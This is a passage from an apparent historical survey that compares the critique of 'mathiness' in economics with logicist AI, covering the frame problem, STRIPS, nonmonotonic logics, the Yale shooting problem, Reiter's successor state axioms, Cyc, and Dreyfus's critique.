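Romer's complaint is nearly the opposite of Leontief's. In *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, a follow-up post, Romer wrote that economists should use more mathematics, and held up Debreu and Bourbaki as models of precision. He objected to conclusions that did not follow from their assumptions, not to unrealistic assumptions. He claimed that a group of economists was using such conclusions to defend price-taking as dogma.

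Andolfatto (2015), a macroeconomist, replied that Romer's complaint about an earlier Lucas paper concerned a sentence of English, not the mathematics. He also disputed Romer's claim that nobody can profit from discovering an idea under price-taking. He and Glenn MacDonald had published a model in which people could profit this way, and they had assumed price-taking only for convenience. Digitopoly's *Mathiness* (2015), by Joshua Gans, agreed that some theory had become sloppy but noted that nobody had tested whether the problem was spreading. Gans suspected that the cause was competition for space in top journals more than politics. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* reports Chris House's view that hand-waving does little harm on a side issue.

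Others stretched "mathiness" to cover their own complaints. Noahpinion (2015), in *Paul Romer on mathiness*, used it to criticize macroeconomists for treating mathematics as a way to describe ideas rather than to predict measurements. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counted six complaints in Romer's paper. These replies don't undermine Romer's objection to Lucas and Moll, because anyone can check the two limits, but the claim that economics as a whole had deteriorated rested on a handful of papers.

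### General equilibrium models in use

Economists still routinely use general equilibrium models, but with specific equations and numbers instead of general assumptions. An essay in Inference, a science review, describes the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model as standard at many central banks. In such a model, households and firms plan ahead, random shocks disturb the economy, and prices often adjust slowly. The economist computes how all markets respond together.

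Macroeconomists have also brought back some of the differences among households that they once removed from their models. In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published a model with many households that differed in wealth. Together, the households behaved almost like a single one, because those who held most of the wealth saved in similar ways. In more recent models, many households have little cash and spend extra income immediately. An interest-rate cut then raises consumption mainly by increasing employment and wages, an effect that a one-household model largely leaves out.

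Trade economists use general equilibrium to estimate what countries gain from trade. Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012 that several popular models share one formula. If λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own products, and ε measures how strongly trade responds to costs, then ending all trade would reduce real income by

1 − λ^(1/ε).

The United States spent about 93 per cent of its income on its own products in 2000. With ε between 5 and 10, the loss would be between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent. This estimate depends on specific assumptions about tastes, technology and competition, including a representative consumer in each country. Nothing this definite follows from the axioms of rational choice alone.

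Governments use larger models of the same kind, which cover dozens of industries, to assess trade agreements before signing them. In 2019 the United States International Trade Commission estimated that the agreement replacing NAFTA would raise American output by 0.35 per cent. That gain depended on how much the model assumed firms value certainty about the rules for digital trade and similar matters. Without that assumption, the model predicted a loss of 0.12 per cent.

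## The logicist programme and the frame problem

Artificial intelligence acquired a formal framework at about the same time as economics. The logicist programme began in 1958, a year before Debreu published *Theory of Value*, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a machine that would store knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. McCarthy chose logic before anyone had built such a machine or knew how much everyday knowledge logic could express.

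### McCarthy's advice taker

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker, so named because people would improve its behaviour by telling it facts instead of reprogramming it. He counted a program as having common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it already knew and what people told it.

In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises state that the desk and the car are at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. A person can walk anywhere within the home, a person in the car can drive anywhere within the county, and someone who goes to a place is then at that place. The advice taker would deduce that walking to the car and then driving leads to the airport. Since the premises include the goal, want(at(I, airport)), it would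 then deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)). A sentence that starts with "do" is a command, which the machine carries out.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told the conference that the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He doubted that the conclusion followed in any serious sense, because a taxi might be cheaper and the right action also depends on when the person has to be at the airport and how fast the car is. He thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. McCarthy replied that the example was only meant for studying a kind of reasoning. He expected the conceptual difficulties to appear even in examples this simple, and thought that researchers who had solved them could easily add complexity. In effect, he treated the missing detail as physicists treat friction, as something to add later.

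### Why logic attracted able people

In most programs, knowledge was mixed with instructions, so only someone who understood the program could change that knowledge. McCarthy (1987), in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, compared this to "education by brain surgery". The truth of a sentence such as "the bridge is closed" doesn't depend on how it is used. It could help one program plan a route and another estimate when a parcel will arrive, and the person who supplied it wouldn't need to know how either program worked.

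Logic also gave the sentences an exact meaning. In *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1987) explains that the designer decides which objects and relations the world contains and matches each symbol to one of them. A sentence follows from others if it is true under every matching that makes the others true. A computer can find such consequences with rules that depend only on the sentences' form. Nilsson imagines a robot that paints boxes green. If its memory holds "all blue things are boxes" and "G17 is blue", it must deduce "G17 is a box" before its painting rule applies. The designer could replace "box" throughout with a meaningless code without changing what the robot does, so the deductions would pass a version of Debreu's test of rigour.

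Researchers could also study knowledge separately from the details of programs. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the stored facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions. They dealt only with the epistemological part, and described a program that would do no searching and only check proofs supplied by a person. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) argued that one solution to the epistemological problems could support many methods of search.

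This separation carries a risk similar to that of Koopmans's division of labour in economics. Axioms can look adequate on paper even if no program could search through their consequences in reasonable time. McCarthy reported in 1987 that programs using general deduction often produced many useless conclusions before they reached the one they needed. He wrote that the original aim, a stock of general facts that any program could use, was "still a goal".

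The alternatives looked weak in 1969. One treated intelligence as the ability to predict the next item in a sequence. McCarthy and Hayes objected that people don't predict their experience item by item. Someone watching a football game may expect a tired team to start fumbling, but doesn't predict every change of light and shadow. Developers now train language models to predict the next piece of text, with great success. The objection may have less force for text than for raw sensation because text already describes the world in terms such as tired teams.

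McCarthy and Hayes also accepted that simulated evolution might produce intelligence that nobody understood, but warned that such a program "might get out of control". They therefore preferred logic partly for safety, a motive they share with alignment theorists.

### The situation calculus

To plan, a program has to reason about change, and McCarthy and Hayes use a language called the situation calculus for this. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one fully, so a program has only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as the position of a block or whether it is raining. The expression result(a, s) means the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. An effect axiom states what an action changes.

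Suppose blocks A, B and C stand on a table with nothing on top of them, and A is red. Moving a block has this effect axiom:

clear(x, s) ∧ clear(y, s) ∧ x ≠ y → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)).

In words, if x and y are different blocks and both are clear in situation s, meaning nothing is on top of them, then x is on y after someone moves it there. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s₁ the situation after someone moves A onto B. Since A and B are clear in s₀, the program can deduce on(A, B, s₁).

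To build a tower, the program would next move C onto A. The effect axiom applies only if C and A are clear in s₁. Both were clear in s₀, but the program can't prove that they still are, because no axiom covers the matter. As far as the axioms go, moving A might have dropped a brick on C. The program can't prove that A is still red either. The designer has to add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged:

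clear(x, s) ∧ x ≠ z → clear(x, result(move(y, z), s))

red(x, s) → red(x, result(move(y, z), s)).

The first means that a clear block stays clear when another block moves, unless that block moves onto it. The second means that a red block stays red when blocks move. The program can now prove that the second move will work, but it needs another frame axiom to prove that A will still be on B afterwards. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that frame axioms do not follow from the other axioms, so designers can't leave them out.

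McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem in an example about a telephone call, in which one person looks up another's number and dials it. Their proof failed because none of their premises implied that the caller would still have a telephone and the other person would still be at home after the caller used the phone book. They added these as hypotheses, which they called "quite ad hoc".

### Counting the frame axioms

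Suppose a program deals with 20 actions and 50 fluents, and each action changes two fluents. Of the 1,000 pairs of an action and a fluent, the designer needs an effect axiom for each of the 40 in which the action changes the fluent, and a frame axiom for each of the other 960. With ten times as many actions and fluents, and still two changes per action, the number of effect axioms increases tenfold to 400, and the number of frame axioms increases about a hundredfold to 99,600.

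This undermined one of logic's main attractions, that people could simply add facts. A designer who introduces a new fluent, such as whether an object is wet, has to go back over all 20 actions. McCarthy had said in his reply to Bar-Hillel that it would be cheating to give the advice taker a separate sentence for every pair of places someone might drive between. Frame axioms required a similar list, this time for pairs of actions and fluents.

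The machine also has to reason with these axioms. To describe the situation fully after ten actions, it must infer at each step that 48 fluents are unchanged. That takes 480 inferences, compared with 20 for the changes. The frame problem therefore involves both stating what stays the same and inferring it efficiently.

A simple general axiom such as "whatever is red stays red" fails because someone may paint a red block. People seem to assume that an action changes nothing unless they have evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that this is hard to express in classical logic because the default has an open-ended list of exceptions, and adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicists later developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. Raphael's *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (1970)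 had no solution yet and invited readers to suggest improvements to the approaches under way.

The charge of premature mathematization depends partly on whether the frame problem comes from intelligence or only from logic. Economists test whether a result is an artefact of an unrealistic assumption by replacing that assumption with a different unrealistic one. A similar check here replaces logic with an ordinary program. The program can store each block's position and colour in memory and move a block by overwriting its position. The block's colour stays the same without any axiom. McCarthy and Hayes suggested borrowing this idea by attaching fluents to a "frame" and stating only which of them an action changes.

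The 960 axioms are therefore an artefact of one way of describing change. But a program that overwrites a single stored colour for each block can't represent the knowledge that a block is either blue or green, which is easy to express in logic. It also gives wrong answers when an action changes something the programmer did not list.

### Conditions and side effects

The effect axiom for moving a block is false, because the block might be glued to the table. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, the page with the number may be missing or the telephone system may be out of order, and they could think of "as many additional difficulties as we wish". In a fixed vocabulary, the simple frame problem has a finite, if tedious, answer, but a list of conditions may never be complete. A longer list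 also makes the axiom harder to use, because the program must prove that every condition holds, including the absence of glue, before it can conclude that the move will work.

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* quotes an illustration of McCarthy's. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle proposes walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. After being told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and he later rejects the correct solution because the boat might leak. Most people would assume that the boat works and that nothing unmentioned matters, but this assumption is hard to put into a list of premises.

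The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. If a robot takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard, the spoon comes out too. The designer can cover such cases with a general law that whatever is in the cup is wherever the cup is. But this law conflicts with a careless answer to the frame problem, such as a frame axiom stating that moving one object leaves every other object where it was. The program would deduce that the spoon is both outside the cupboard and still in it, and this contradiction would make the axioms useless.

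Researchers still use these distinctions. *ProRAC* (2025) examined language models' mistakes in reasoning about actions and related them to the three classical problems. The models lost track of objects' states, overlooked indirect effects and sometimes ignored conditions that the task had specified. The comparison is loose, because a language model has no axioms that a designer could have left out. The models in the study are also now old.

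### Dennett's robots

Dennett used the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, which he introduced with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on another irrelevant proof when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

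More frame axioms would not help R1D1, because frame axioms exist to support proofs like the one it makes about the walls. R2D1 fails because it must examine each implication before ignoring it. Both robots need a way to leave most of what they know unexamined.

Dennett argues that the frame problem would remain even if we solved the problem of induction, which is how to justify expectations about the future. Some people thought the two problems were the same. He supposes that R1D1 knows every relevant probability. It believes with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves, and with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others in time. An agent that tried to maximize expected utility would face the same difficulty, because having correct probabilities doesn't tell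 it which ones to look up.

Dennett gave AI credit for discovering a deep problem that generations of philosophers had missed. Philosophers could describe thinking without building anything that thinks. A robot starts out knowing nothing, so its designers have to notice even banal facts, such as that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. This supports the case for formalizing early, since writing the axioms exposed the gap. But Bar-Hillel had seen much of the problem in 1958, before the situation calculus existed. He doubted that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those relevant to an arbitrary problem and those that were not.

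McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, proposed reserving "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved by nonmonotonic reasoning. For the wider problem he liked the name "prediction problem", which the AI researcher Drew McDermott had used.

### Fodor and relevance

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He held that some parts of the mind, such as those for perception, can use only limited information. For example, an optical illusion about the length of two lines persists even after you have measured them. But when a person forms a belief, anything they know might be relevant, just as evidence from one science can bear on a theory in another. Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining belief formation as computation.

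One reply is that a search engine can find two unrelated words among billions of pages almost instantly, so a process can draw on a whole body of information without examining all of it. According to the encyclopedia entry, this only helps someone who already knows which words to look up. Another reply is that people also overlook consequences, so a robot need not be perfect. Fodor objected that a robot with a rule of thumb for when to stop considering consequences must still stop somewhere, and the original question was where. Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, expected rules of relevance to lead to an infinite regress. Dietrich and Fields argue that Fodor's account assumes an ideal of rationality and is incompatible with the view that the mind is computational.

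Language models are evidence against Fodor's general conclusion. They are computations, and they often apply relevant knowledge to questions on almost any subject, although nobody wrote them rules of relevance. But they don't meet his challenge to the logicists, because their designers did not supply their knowledge as a list of separate sentences.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so that flicking the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The same trick can change the number of frame axioms. Suppose one of the 50 fluents is whether the fridge is on, and we replace each of the other 49, such as "A is red", with a fluent that is true when A is red and the fridge is on, or when neither is the case. The new set of fluents can express exactly the same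 facts, but switching the fridge on or off changes all 50.

As the encyclopedia entry notes, logic can state the effect on fridgeons concisely, so the trick creates no technical difficulty. But it shows that "most things stay the same" is true only in a well-chosen vocabulary, which the designer has to choose because logic doesn't supply it. Nilsson accepted that designers have to invent the objects and relations in their descriptions of the world, and thought they could revise them when the machine performed badly. Those revisions require a working machine, but in 1985 McCarthy acknowledged that the reasoning program he had proposed 27 years earlier still did not exist.

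## Repairs to the logical framework and what they achieved

A planning program needs a way to assume that an action leaves most things unchanged. The first widely used method handled that assumption outside the logic, and logicists then spent about twenty years trying to express it within the logic.

### STRIPS

In 1969 Cordell Green built a planner that treated each task as a theorem to prove. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, objected that every time the robot moved, Green's program might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been. Their own planner, STRIPS, stores a set of logical sentences about a single moment and describes each action with a precondition and two lists. For moving block C from the table onto block A, these would be:

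- **Precondition:** C and A are clear, and C is on the table.
- **Delete list:** A is clear; C is on the table.
- **Add list:** C is on A.

STRIPS works out the result of an action by removing the sentences on the delete list, inserting those on the add list and keeping the rest. If A was red and on top of B, and neither fact is on the delete list, STRIPS keeps both without needing a frame axiom or proof. It uses a theorem prover only for questions about a single moment, such as whether the action's precondition holds.

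The drawback is that the program can't reason about the assumption, which is now part of its machinery and not one of its sentences. Nilsson and Fikes immediately faced a version of the ramification problem. A robot that knows where two boxes are might infer that they are next to each other and store that conclusion. When it pushes one box away, the stored sentence becomes false but isn't on any delete list. They dealt with this by recording which basic facts each inferred sentence depends on, so that the sentence is deleted when those facts are. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which facts are basic.

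For many years, as Fikes and Nilsson later recalled, research on automatic planning often relied on this representation.

### Default logic and circumscription

Logicists wanted programs to combine reasoning about what stays the same with the rest of their knowledge, including incomplete knowledge such as "the block is either blue or green". In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published two proposals for doing this.

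Raymond Reiter's default logic adds a new kind of rule. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, gives an example in which Alice is in a room and Bob enters. The axioms imply that Bob is now in the room, but not that Alice still is. Reiter's rule lets a program conclude that someone who was in the room before an action is still there afterwards, as long as this is consistent with its other information. If the program is later told that Alice left as Bob came in, it withdraws the conclusion.

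This is circular, because what is consistent depends on what the program can conclude, including by such rules. Reiter handled the circularity by defining an "extension" as a set of conclusions that you get back exactly when you start from the axioms and apply every default consistent with the set. Some theories have several extensions. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, then Richard Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A program that accepts only what holds in every extension will draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

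McCarthy's method, circumscription, tells the program to assume that as little as possible is abnormal. He later applied it to the frame problem with a single axiom:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s)).

In words, a fact f that holds in situation s still holds after action a, unless f is abnormal with respect to a in s. The designer adds an axiom saying that a block's colour is abnormal with respect to painting the block, and similar axioms for the other changes. The program then considers only minimal models of the axioms. A model is minimal if removing any of its abnormalities would mean adding others or violating an axiom. Whatever is true in all the minimal models counts as a conclusion. If this had worked, one axiom would have replaced all 960 frame axioms in the example with 20 actions and 50 fluents.

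### The Yale shooting problem

Neither proposal had been tested much. Lifschitz notes that Reiter did not try his rule on any specific domain in 1980, and that nobody else had by 1987. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott complained that logicians studied the technical properties of these systems while practitioners wrote default rules by intuition. Hardly anyone checked whether the logics gave the answers people intended. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, did so with a very small example.

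Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots another person. Besides McCarthy's axiom, the theory states that the victim is alive at the start, that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them and is abnormal with respect to their being alive. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and the victim should die. But the theory has two minimal models.

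| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The person stops being alive at the shot |
| Unintended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

The intended model comes from making assumptions in the order of events. If we first assume that nothing abnormal happens during the loading or the wait, then the person is alive and the gun is loaded when the shot is fired, so the axioms force an abnormality at that point.

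The other model comes from reasoning backward, starting with the assumption that nothing abnormal happens at the shot. The person then survives, so the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

Some abnormality is unavoidable, because the shot produces one if the gun stays loaded, and the gun becoming unloaded is itself an abnormality. Each model has exactly one abnormality, and a different one, so neither model is more normal than the other. The program can conclude only that the person ends up either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with default logic, with a third nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and with a different way of representing time.

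According to a review of the paper's revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), the original won a best paper award. Many logicists responded with new repairs. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the model where the person dies. Hanks and McDermott agreed that this gave the right answer in this case, but thought that the preference itself was then the real theory of reasoning. In their view, people had chosen it because they already knew what the answer should be. They also thought that expressing it as a circumscription axiom added nothing, and called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations".

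The preference also fails in other stories, such as one where you park a car in the morning and find it gone in the evening. There, the preference implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment. McDermott, who soon gave up on the logicist programme, had good reason to doubt that any general rule for minimizing abnormality would capture common sense.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

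The repair that lasted didn't need a nonmonotonic logic. In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed stating which actions could have caused a given change, as *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* recounts. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined this idea with the effect axioms into one "successor state axiom" for each fluent F:

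F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here γ⁺ lists every way in which an action can make F true, and γ⁻ every way in which an action can make it false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. For the colour red, this becomes

red(x, result(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, red) ∨ (red(x, s) ∧ ¬∃c(a = paint(x, c) ∧ c ≠ red)).

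A block is red after an action if the action was painting it red, or if the block was already red and the action was not painting it another colour. The variable a can stand for any action, so the axiom covers moving blocks and opening doors without mentioning them. In the Yale example, the axiom for "loaded" lists no action that unloads the gun, so the gun is still loaded after the wait and the shot kills the person.

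With 20 actions and 50 fluents, the designer now needs 50 of these axioms instead of 40 effect axioms and 960 frame axioms. Most are short, because together they list only 40 changes. With ten times as many actions and fluents, the designer needs 500 axioms instead of 100,000. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, adds one axiom per action for the conditions under which it is possible, bringing the total to 70 in the smaller case. For 20 actions, the theory also needs another 190 axioms to state that differently named actions are different, but a program can generate them.

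Reiter's method assumes that the designer has listed every cause of change. If the designer later learns that red blocks fade in the sun, adding this as a new fact would contradict the axiom for red, so the designer has to rewrite the axiom. McCarthy had wanted people to be able to improve a program just by telling it things. Reiter's axioms stay within classical logic because the designer has already made the nonmonotonic step of deciding that the list of causes is complete.

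Reiter called this a simple solution "(sometimes)" in his subtitle. Soutchanski explains that it covers actions that happen one at a time and have definite outcomes, and that it ignores their duration. Designers also have to work out indirect effects themselves, so the axiom for the spoon's position has to mention moving the cup.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor state axioms make it easy to state what stays the same, but not to infer it. To describe all 50 fluents after ten actions, a program still has to make 500 inferences. Thielscher instead gives each action an axiom that states the difference between the whole state before it and the whole state after it. This is similar to STRIPS's two lists, but expressed in the logic. With successor state axioms, a program that has only one question to answer can also work backwards. To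 find out whether A is red after ten actions, it applies the axiom for red ten times and ignores fluents that don't affect A's colour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". That is fair for the narrow problem McCarthy and Hayes ran into, but the solution doesn't help a program discover what an action changes or decide which conclusions are worth drawing. Dennett's robot R1D1 could use Reiter's axioms to prove that pulling the wagon out of the room won't change the colour of the walls, but the bomb would still go off while the robot was proving such irrelevant facts.

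### Naive physics

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, thought logicists spent too much time on toy problems such as stacking blocks. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979), he called for a large formal theory of what ordinary people know about the physical world, and wanted researchers to write it before they worried about programs that could use it.

Hayes began with liquids, which are awkward because they don't come in stable objects. If you pour two cups of water into a bowl, neither cupful remains a separate thing, so he often identified a body of liquid by its container. He also described events as "histories", pieces of space and time with natural boundaries. He hoped this would ease the frame problem, since two things whose histories never meet can't affect each other.

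Doyle (1986), in *How To Frame It*, defended a similar order of work. He advised students to flounder informally in an unfamiliar subject, then formalize it and keep revising, and to find the right theory before asking whether a computer could use it. This is close to Nelson's view that informal theory should come first. But without a working program, a theorist can test the axioms only against intuition and hand-made examples, and the Yale example shows how easily a plausible theory can have consequences its designer never noticed. Researchers formalized parts of naive physics, but nobody completed the theory Hayes had in mind.

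### Cyc

Douglas Lenat did build a program, Cyc, and put far more labour into it. He started it in 1984 to write down the common sense that books leave out because readers already have it. Examples in Lenat (1995) include "You have to be awake to eat", and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found such knowledge. They took sentences from ordinary texts and asked what a reader had to know to understand them. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. The staff would record that animals have heads, that barns have roofs, and that an animal normally has only one head and doesn't share it. They tried to make each rule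 as general as possible. A single rule about biological classification replaced roughly a hundred million separate statements, such as that a moose is not a mouse.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, puts the cost of the first decade at $100 million. Lenat's estimate of the number of rules was too low by a factor of about a hundred, which suggests that he had little idea how much knowledge common sense requires, although he had already decided to write it down by hand.

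Cyc also tested McCarthy and Hayes's separation of a program's knowledge from how it finds answers. Its staff wrote the knowledge in a very expressive logic. A general theorem prover could in principle have drawn all the conclusions, but it was far too slow, so the staff added specialized reasoning programs, each for one kind of question. One stores in advance which places lie inside which others, so it can immediately confirm that Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 of these programs by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat reported that more than a million queries in a row had reached the general theorem prover and timed out. Around 2013 the staff switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

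Lenat and Marcus call the original plan, to use one language and one fast method of reasoning for everything, a trap. They think such a method probably doesn't exist. Their view is strong evidence against general deduction as a way to build intelligence, because Lenat had tried hardest to make it work. It is weaker evidence against storing knowledge as logical sentences, which Cyc continued to do.

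Cyc eventually found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing after it learned from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and inferred that they knew each other. But Lenat had expected a program with enough common sense to learn the rest by reading, and Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever reached general intelligence.

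Opinions differ about what went wrong with Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that it had little influence on other researchers partly because it was a closed system. Even Wolfram, who calls it a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), never managed to use it. Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Lenat's goal was right and that somebody still has to reach it. Secrecy can explain why others didn't build on Cyc, but not why forty years of work inside the company fell short of Lenat's own aim.

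### Logic in use

Logic has worked better where designers could limit the subject. Planning programs still use descriptions much like those in STRIPS. PDDL, the standard language for these descriptions, came from a committee that McDermott led in 1998. A PDDL description lists each action's preconditions and effects, and the planner assumes that nothing else changes.

Reiter's default logic recovered unexpectedly. In 1987 researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog, which treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, had been applying a simple form of default logic. Lifschitz also points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality, not Reiter's original rule. That rule gives the right answer in the Yale example if the designer writes the effects of actions as one-way rules, as logic programs do. The unintended model requires reasoning backwards from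 the person's survival to an unloaded gun. With one-way rules, nothing implies that the gun is unloaded, so by default it stays loaded.

Answer set programming, which grew out of this discovery, uses fast solvers to find the sets of conclusions that fit a list of such rules. Spack, a tool for installing scientific software on supercomputers, uses one of these solvers to choose compatible versions of programs.

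Ontologies are organized vocabularies with logical definitions. SNOMED CT, a medical ontology, covers hundreds of thousands of terms, and software can deduce from the definitions that one disease is a kind of another. Most ontologies use a restricted logic, which makes the deductions fast but can't express everything a doctor might say.

Program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires, is especially suited to logic. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note from McCarthy's computer files, observes that nobody could deduce what a program does until someone had defined the programming language mathematically. It predicts that common-sense physics will also become deductive, after a long period of slow work. But the designers of a programming language can decide exactly what each instruction changes, whereas nobody decides what happens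 when a robot pulls a wagon. Verifiers have their own frame problem, since they must show that a piece of code leaves the rest of the computer's memory unchanged. Separation logic, a widely used method, solves this problem with a "frame rule", under which anything true of memory that the code doesn't touch remains true.

These tools are useful, but solving the technical frame problem did little to give machines common sense. Language models acquired it by training on text, without successor state axioms or default rules. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT had said there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. They proposed pairing language models with a system like Cyc, so that each could check the other. Developers have since got rid of most such mistakes without Cyc. A similar pairing succeeded in mathematics, where logical proof checkers verified major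 AI-written proofs in 2026, but mathematicians already had precise definitions and axioms for the checkers to use.

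## The critics of logicist AI and how they were received

While logicists repaired their framework, critics argued that no repair would be enough. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI from outside the field in 1965, and Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, turned against logic in 1974. Drew McDermott was the most awkward critic for the logicists because he had been one of them until shortly before he published his case against logicism in 1987.

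### Dreyfus and the racehorse

In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, with these predictions. He thought the field had stalled after early successes. Researchers on machine translation had quickly built automatic dictionaries, but five government agencies had since spent about $16 million without getting good translations. A chess program that Simon helped write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

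Dreyfus blamed these difficulties partly on the problem of relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. If a second program chose which facts to check, it would need its own way of telling what was relevant, and so on without end. Dreyfus had described much of the wider frame problem long before Dennett told his story about the three robots.

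He sorted intelligent activities into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation | Yes |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, proofs in simple areas of mathematics | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in harder areas of mathematics | Only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Natural language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | No |

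Dreyfus criticized researchers for expecting methods that worked on theorems to work on ordinary language as well. He did not object to logic itself, which he considered the best example of a formal language, and he reported that a program by Hao Wang had proved 52 theorems of logic in under five minutes.

The table is out of date, since digital computers now do everything in it. But Dreyfus also observed that people usually learn non-formal activities from examples, without appealing to rules. Language models learn from examples too, so he was right about the method, but he wrongly expected real progress on language to require "computers of an entirely different sort", perhaps resembling the brain.

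### Papert's rebuttal and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He called Dreyfus irresponsible and technically incompetent. He complained that Dreyfus took difficulties that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had reported in particular programs and declared that no program could overcome them.

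Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game with that phrase as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was not a significant advance, Dreyfus was only denying that computers would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluding themselves. If it was, he said, Dreyfus's way of finding the limits of computers had just failed.

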